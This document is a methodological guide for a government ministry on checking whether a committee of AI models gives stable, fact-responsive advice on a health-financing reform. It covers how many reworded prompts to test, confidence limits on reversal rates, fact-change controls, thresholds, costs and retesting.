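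Most careful rewordings seem to pass review. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a model rewrote 285 prompts, and 262 passed checks on meaning, constraints, natural English and whether the wording had really changed. For *Same Question, Different Answers*, people judged whether about 1,250 pairs of questions meant exactly the same thing, with 92% to 98% agreement. None of these reviewers had a stake in the answers. Officials on opposite sides of a reform would probably reject more, so a team that needs 59 wordings might draft 80.

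### How many variants to run

The ministry runs the official wording once and records the recommendation, say option B. It then runs each approved wording once and counts a reversal whenever the committee ends on another option. If n wordings produce no reversals, the highest reversal rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

To see why, suppose that a share r of all such wordings would reverse the recommendation. A wording picked at random leaves it unchanged with probability 1 − r, and n of them all leave it unchanged with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect, and warn against inferring from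 so little data that a treatment is harmless.

Turned round, the formula gives the number of wordings the ministry needs. To rule out a reversal rate of 5%,

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.05) = 58.4

so it needs 59. The table also shows how much a single reversal weakens the result.

| Wordings run | Upper limit with no reversals | Upper limit with one reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 7.8% |
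| 93 | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Shimao and colleagues used 20 wordings for each case. If a committee gives the same answer to all 20, that rules out only reversal rates above about 14%. A ministry that wants to rule out reversal rates above 5%, even if one wording reverses the answer, has to plan for 93 wordings from the start.

Other fields use the same arithmetic. When surgeons have not seen a particular complication in n patients, and n is more than 30, they can take 3 ÷ n as the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*). For 59 patients, the limit is 5.1%. A common method in nuclear safety also needs 59 runs of a simulation for a 95% chance that at least one run exceeds the level that 95% of runs stay below (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017, *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric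 Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*).

The guarantee no longer holds if the team can privately repeat the test with new sets of wordings. Suppose 5% of wordings would reverse the recommendation. A single set of 59 has only a 4.8% chance of showing no reversals, but a team that tries five sets has a 22% chance that at least one will show none. The assurer should therefore keep a log of every run, including those the team abandoned.

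### What the upper limit covers

The formula assumes that the ministry draws its wordings at random and independently from a larger population. If the 59 wordings are 20 sentences with trivial variations on each, they provide little more evidence than 20 would. NIST, the US standards institute, draws a related distinction in its AI 800-3 guidance between accuracy on a fixed set of test questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Before the ministry applies its result from the 59 wordings to one that an official will write next month, it has to argue that the new wording resembles those it tested.

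The limit also applies only to the kinds of variant in the sample. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable shift in four models' choices across the accepted rewrites, but cautions that other rewordings might produce one. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of variant in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*. They asked seven models for advice on medical, financial, career and legal decisions, describing the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of failure. "A 60% chance of a favorable outcome" became a 40% chance of not achieving it. The advice (yes, no or uncertain) changed in 32.4% of comparisons. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.6% of comparisons switched between yes and no.

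Suppose all 59 wordings of the health-financing case describe 60% of villages as keeping their clinic. Even if the committee gives the same answer to all of them, the ministry can't tell how it would answer a version that describes 40% as losing theirs. The reviewers may not accept that version as harmless, since the choice of description can carry a hint. The ministry can then test such wordings as a group and count their results separately, or state both percentages in the official text. Zhang and colleagues found that putting the probabilities into a standard form cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

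A test result for one kind of question may not hold for another. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested eight models on institutional decisions that written rules settled, and emotional details in the case had almost no effect. A committee that checks whether patients qualify for a subsidy might pass easily because written rules settle that question too. Passing would not be evidence of how well the same committee chooses among three insurance designs, where no rule gives the answer.

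### Repeating the same wording

Running each wording once measures the variation that a minister with only one transcript faces, whatever its cause. To find the cause, the ministry can run ten of the wordings five times each. Each of these wordings then provides ten pairs of identical runs, or 100 pairs in all.

Repeating runs with the same wording helps show whether disagreement comes from the wording or from the service itself. Suppose two runs with different wordings disagree 32% of the time. If runs with the same wording disagree 30% of the time, the service itself varies and rewriting the case will not help much. If they never disagree, the wording causes the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on three models, with three repeats of each version, and found much more disagreement between the two descriptions than between repeats of the same description.

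The 50 runs do not count as 50 wordings in the formula, because runs that repeat the same wording share its peculiarities. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues resampled whole scenarios, each with all its answers, when they calculated their margins of error.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times unchanged and wrote five paraphrases of it. This was enough to compare 15 models across almost 200 tasks, but it gives little information about any single task. A ministry with only one health-financing case needs many more wordings of it.

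### Changing the facts

The same reviewers agree in advance on a few changes to the case and on how the advice should respond. If the committee recommended option B, the public plan alongside private ones, the list might be:

| Change | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Parliament lowers the spending cap below the cost of B's subsidies | The committee drops B |
| The public plan would take eight years to set up | The committee drops B |
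| A court forbids the state to subsidise insurance | The committee drops B |
| The commission meets on Thursday instead of Tuesday | No change |

The ministry could test each change to the case in 20 different wordings. Changing the meeting day serves as a control, because the day should not affect the advice. Without this control, a committee that changes its advice after any edit would seem to be responding to the relevant facts.

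*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested which facts drove four models' decisions to look at safety evidence by changing cases in directions fixed beforehand. When inspection was free, models that had skipped the evidence chose to inspect it in 91% to 100% of the selected cases. Raising the severity of the possible harm changed 79% to 100% of decisions, but changing its probability was not decisive. A change in presentation that added no relevant information also reversed the decision in 48% to 80% of selected cases near the dividing line. A model can respond to both facts and presentation, so the ministry has to test for both.

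The ministry should test each change in a new run, so that the models can't see their earlier answers. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide priority for treatment between two patients, then added a sentence about the patients' backgrounds. In half of the 32 comparisons, the effect of that sentence depended on whether the model could see its earlier answer. If officials plan to ask the committee follow-up questions in one conversation, the ministry should test that separately.

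The changes should also be firm facts, such as a law or a court ruling. When new information is uncertain, good advice should move only part of the way. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) works out how far for financial advice that depends on a client's stated tolerance for risk. People's answers vary when somebody asks them again, so only a share ρ of the variation in answers reflects real differences in attitude. Other facts about the client already predict a share R². The estimate of the client's attitude should then move by

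(ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

or a third of the change in the answer. A consultant's revised estimate of option B's cost is uncertain in the same way. A committee that kept recommending B after a small revision might be right to do so.

### Comparing with simpler advice

A stable committee may be no better than a simpler method. To find out, the ministry should put the same 59 wordings to a single model, and also to the five members separately, who then vote without discussion. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai recommend this kind of comparison for later research, with the same model and settings in each condition.

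Because every method receives the same wordings, the ministry can compare the methods wording by wording. Suppose the committee departs from its usual recommendation on 12 wordings and the plain vote departs from its own on 4, including 2 on which both depart. That leaves 10 wordings on which only the committee departed and 2 on which only the vote did. If discussion made no difference to stability, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The ministry would have good reason to use the vote, unless the committee did better on the changed facts.

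Asking the committee to advise on past decisions shows whether its advice fits what happened, which rewording the questions cannot show. The ministry would choose decisions made after the models' training data ends, and give the committee only documents from before each decision. Later facts, such as whether a reform stayed within its budget, are better evidence of the advice's quality than the government's own choice. Few decisions will be both recent enough that the models don't know the result and old enough to have one, and with a sample of ten, even nine right answers are compatible with a true accuracy of 61%.

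### Reading three results

Suppose the ministry tests three committees, and all of them recommend option B on the official wording. The results are invented.

| | Follows the facts | Ignores the facts | Splits between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 harmless wordings (A, B, C) | 0, 59, 0 | 0, 59, 0 | 28, 31, 0 |
| Dropped B after a decisive change | 57 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| 20 runs with a new meeting day (A, B, C) | 0, 20, 0 | 0, 20, 0 | 9, 11, 0 |

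Officials may forward option B from the committee that follows the facts, with reasons they have checked themselves, but they should first read the three runs that failed to respond. If all three concerned the court ruling, the committee missed it in 3 of 20 runs, and a lawyer should check that part of the advice. Passing the tests doesn't show that B is the best option, because an error shared by all the members would persist through every rewording.

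The committee that ignores the facts also has a perfect record on rewording, but its recommendation is worthless to the minister because it would have recommended B even if B were illegal or unaffordable. Officials may still read its transcripts for arguments they had overlooked. Averaging its two scores would hide the problem, since 100% for stability and 3% for responsiveness give a respectable-looking 52%. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues keep their safety scores out of their overall average because an average can conceal rare but catastrophic failures.

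Officials may take a shortlist of A and B, with the counts for each, from the committee that splits. It never recommended C, so with 95% confidence fewer than 5% of similar wordings would produce C. The ministry should then have its own economists compare A and B. If the two options cost about the same and cover the same people, the minister can choose between them on grounds that parliament can debate. If the economists find that A breaks the spending cap, the options were never nearly equal and the committee has overlooked something important. Officials should also interpret the committee's result of 58 out of 60 with care, because it already avoided B in 47% of runs before anybody changed the facts.

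The ministry might try to end the split by shortening the members' memory or removing the chair's mandate. Either change would create a new committee, which would need a new test on wordings the designers have not used for tuning.

### Thresholds

How much instability a ministry can accept depends on the stakes and on how closely people check the advice. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores an agent should meet before it moves from a trial into real use, with higher minimums where nobody reviews the output. They argue that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone. The Government Analysis Function wants more checking when a decision rests heavily on one analysis, when the method is new and when the public will feel the effects.

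For AI committees, a ministry could start from these figures, which are a proposal and rest on no experiment:

| Use of the advice | Harmless wordings | Reversal rate ruled out if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| List of arguments for officials to check | None | Not applicable |
| One of several sources for a decision | 20 | 14% |
| Main recommendation to a minister | 59 | 5% |
| Advice on many individual cases | 299 | 1% |

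The last row is strict because even a low rate of reversals can affect many people. If a committee advised on 40,000 asylum claims a year and the wording reversed its advice on 1% of them, 400 people would get different advice because of how an official had phrased the file. The 299 wordings would also have to come from many different claims.

If a committee does not meet its threshold, officials can move it to a less demanding use. They should not lower the threshold once they know the result.

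### Cost and retesting

The full test of one committee on the health-financing case takes 180 runs: the official wording, 59 variants, 40 extra repeats and 80 runs with changed facts. With five members and 20 rounds, that is 18,000 messages. If each takes 4,000 tokens of prompt and 200 of output, and a million tokens cost $2 for prompts and $10 for output, the total is

72 × $2 + 3.6 × $10 = $180

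These prices are illustrative, and models that reason at length before answering could cost many times more. The comparison with a single model and a plain vote adds only 354 messages. People's time costs more than the computing. Four reviewers who spend five minutes on each of 80 draft wordings need about 27 hours in total.

A pass applies only to the version that the ministry tested. The ministry needs to repeat the full test if it adopts a new model, rewrites a persona or changes the voting rule. A newer model may not be more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only slightly.

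Companies can also change a service without telling users, as Vasilyev found, so the ministry needs a small, regular check. It could run ten of the approved wordings every week. If an update reversed the recommendation for 20% of wordings, ten runs would show at least one reversal 89% of the time. If it did so for only 5% of wordings, that chance would fall to 40%.

The members' preference scores can shift before their final choice changes. Gibson and colleagues chose 20 runs per condition because that was enough to measure a small shift in a model's average score, while measuring the rate of reversals precisely would have taken an impractical number of runs. If option B's average falls from 0.60 to 0.45 after an update, the ministry has reason to repeat the full test even though B still wins.

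### What existing practice adds

Analysts who build policy models routinely do sensitivity analysis. They change an input, such as the number of hospital visits per person, by 10% and record how much the estimated cost changes. They can test a committee in much the same way by changing the facts of its case. But the names and order of the columns in its data can also affect a committee's advice. Analysts used to spreadsheets may not think to vary these, because they don't affect a spreadsheet's total.

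The Government Analysis Function treats AI as a "black box", a model whose workings people cannot easily see or explain. It therefore puts more weight on expert checks of the output, automatic tests for unexpected behaviour and regular reports on the model's "health". Analysts can also set a sunset date, after which nobody should use the model without a review. The repeatability standard requires the same outputs from the same inputs, but a committee can meet it and still change its advice when the input is reworded. Departments that apply the guidance to AI committees should therefore add the tests on variants.

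The UK energy department teaches trainee assurers to find faults by giving them a deliberately sabotaged model. A similar exercise would work well for AI committees. A health ministry could plant an error in a case, such as a subsidy bill ten times too small, and see whether the committee notices it, and then whether the officials who read the committee's report do.

UK departments should also publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year. These are models that strongly influence spending, or in which an error could do serious financial, legal or reputational damage. A committee that advised on health financing would qualify, but departments may leave out models for policies still under development. The ministry could lodge the full record with the national auditor before the minister decides, and publish it when the policy is announced. The record should include:

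- the case, the prompts, the personas and the model versions
- every approved and rejected wording, with the reviewers' reasons
- the recommendation from every run, including failed and abandoned ones
- the results for the single model and the plain vote
- the name of the responsible official and the sunset date.

Even a full record may not settle which committee to use, because one with a rural official and one without might both pass every test but recommend different options. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a similar problem in a Cambridge study by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who compared four ways of finding the themes in 63 United Nations documents on AI.

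| Method | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts read the texts | The deepest reading, including unstated assumptions | Slow |
| Analysts worked with a customised GPT-4 and a written protocol | 713 labels with quotations, 12 themes | Followed instructions inconsistently |
| A script sent every document to a GPT model | 473 labels with quotations, 57 overlapping themes cut to 9 | People had to decide which themes to merge |
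| A statistical program grouped words that occur together | 14 rough topics | No quotations to check |

All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights and security, but they differed in speed, depth and human control. Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing among them. Even the automated script depended on people, because whoever wrote the rules for merging 57 themes into nine decided what those nine would be. Turobov and Coyle recommend that every analysis have a written protocol and that the department's accountable officer sign an acknowledgement of the trade-offs.

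The same applies when a ministry has two committees that both pass the tests but disagree. Running them again would only confirm the disagreement. An official has to decide whether the rural districts belong on the panel, put the reasons in writing and show the minister both recommendations.
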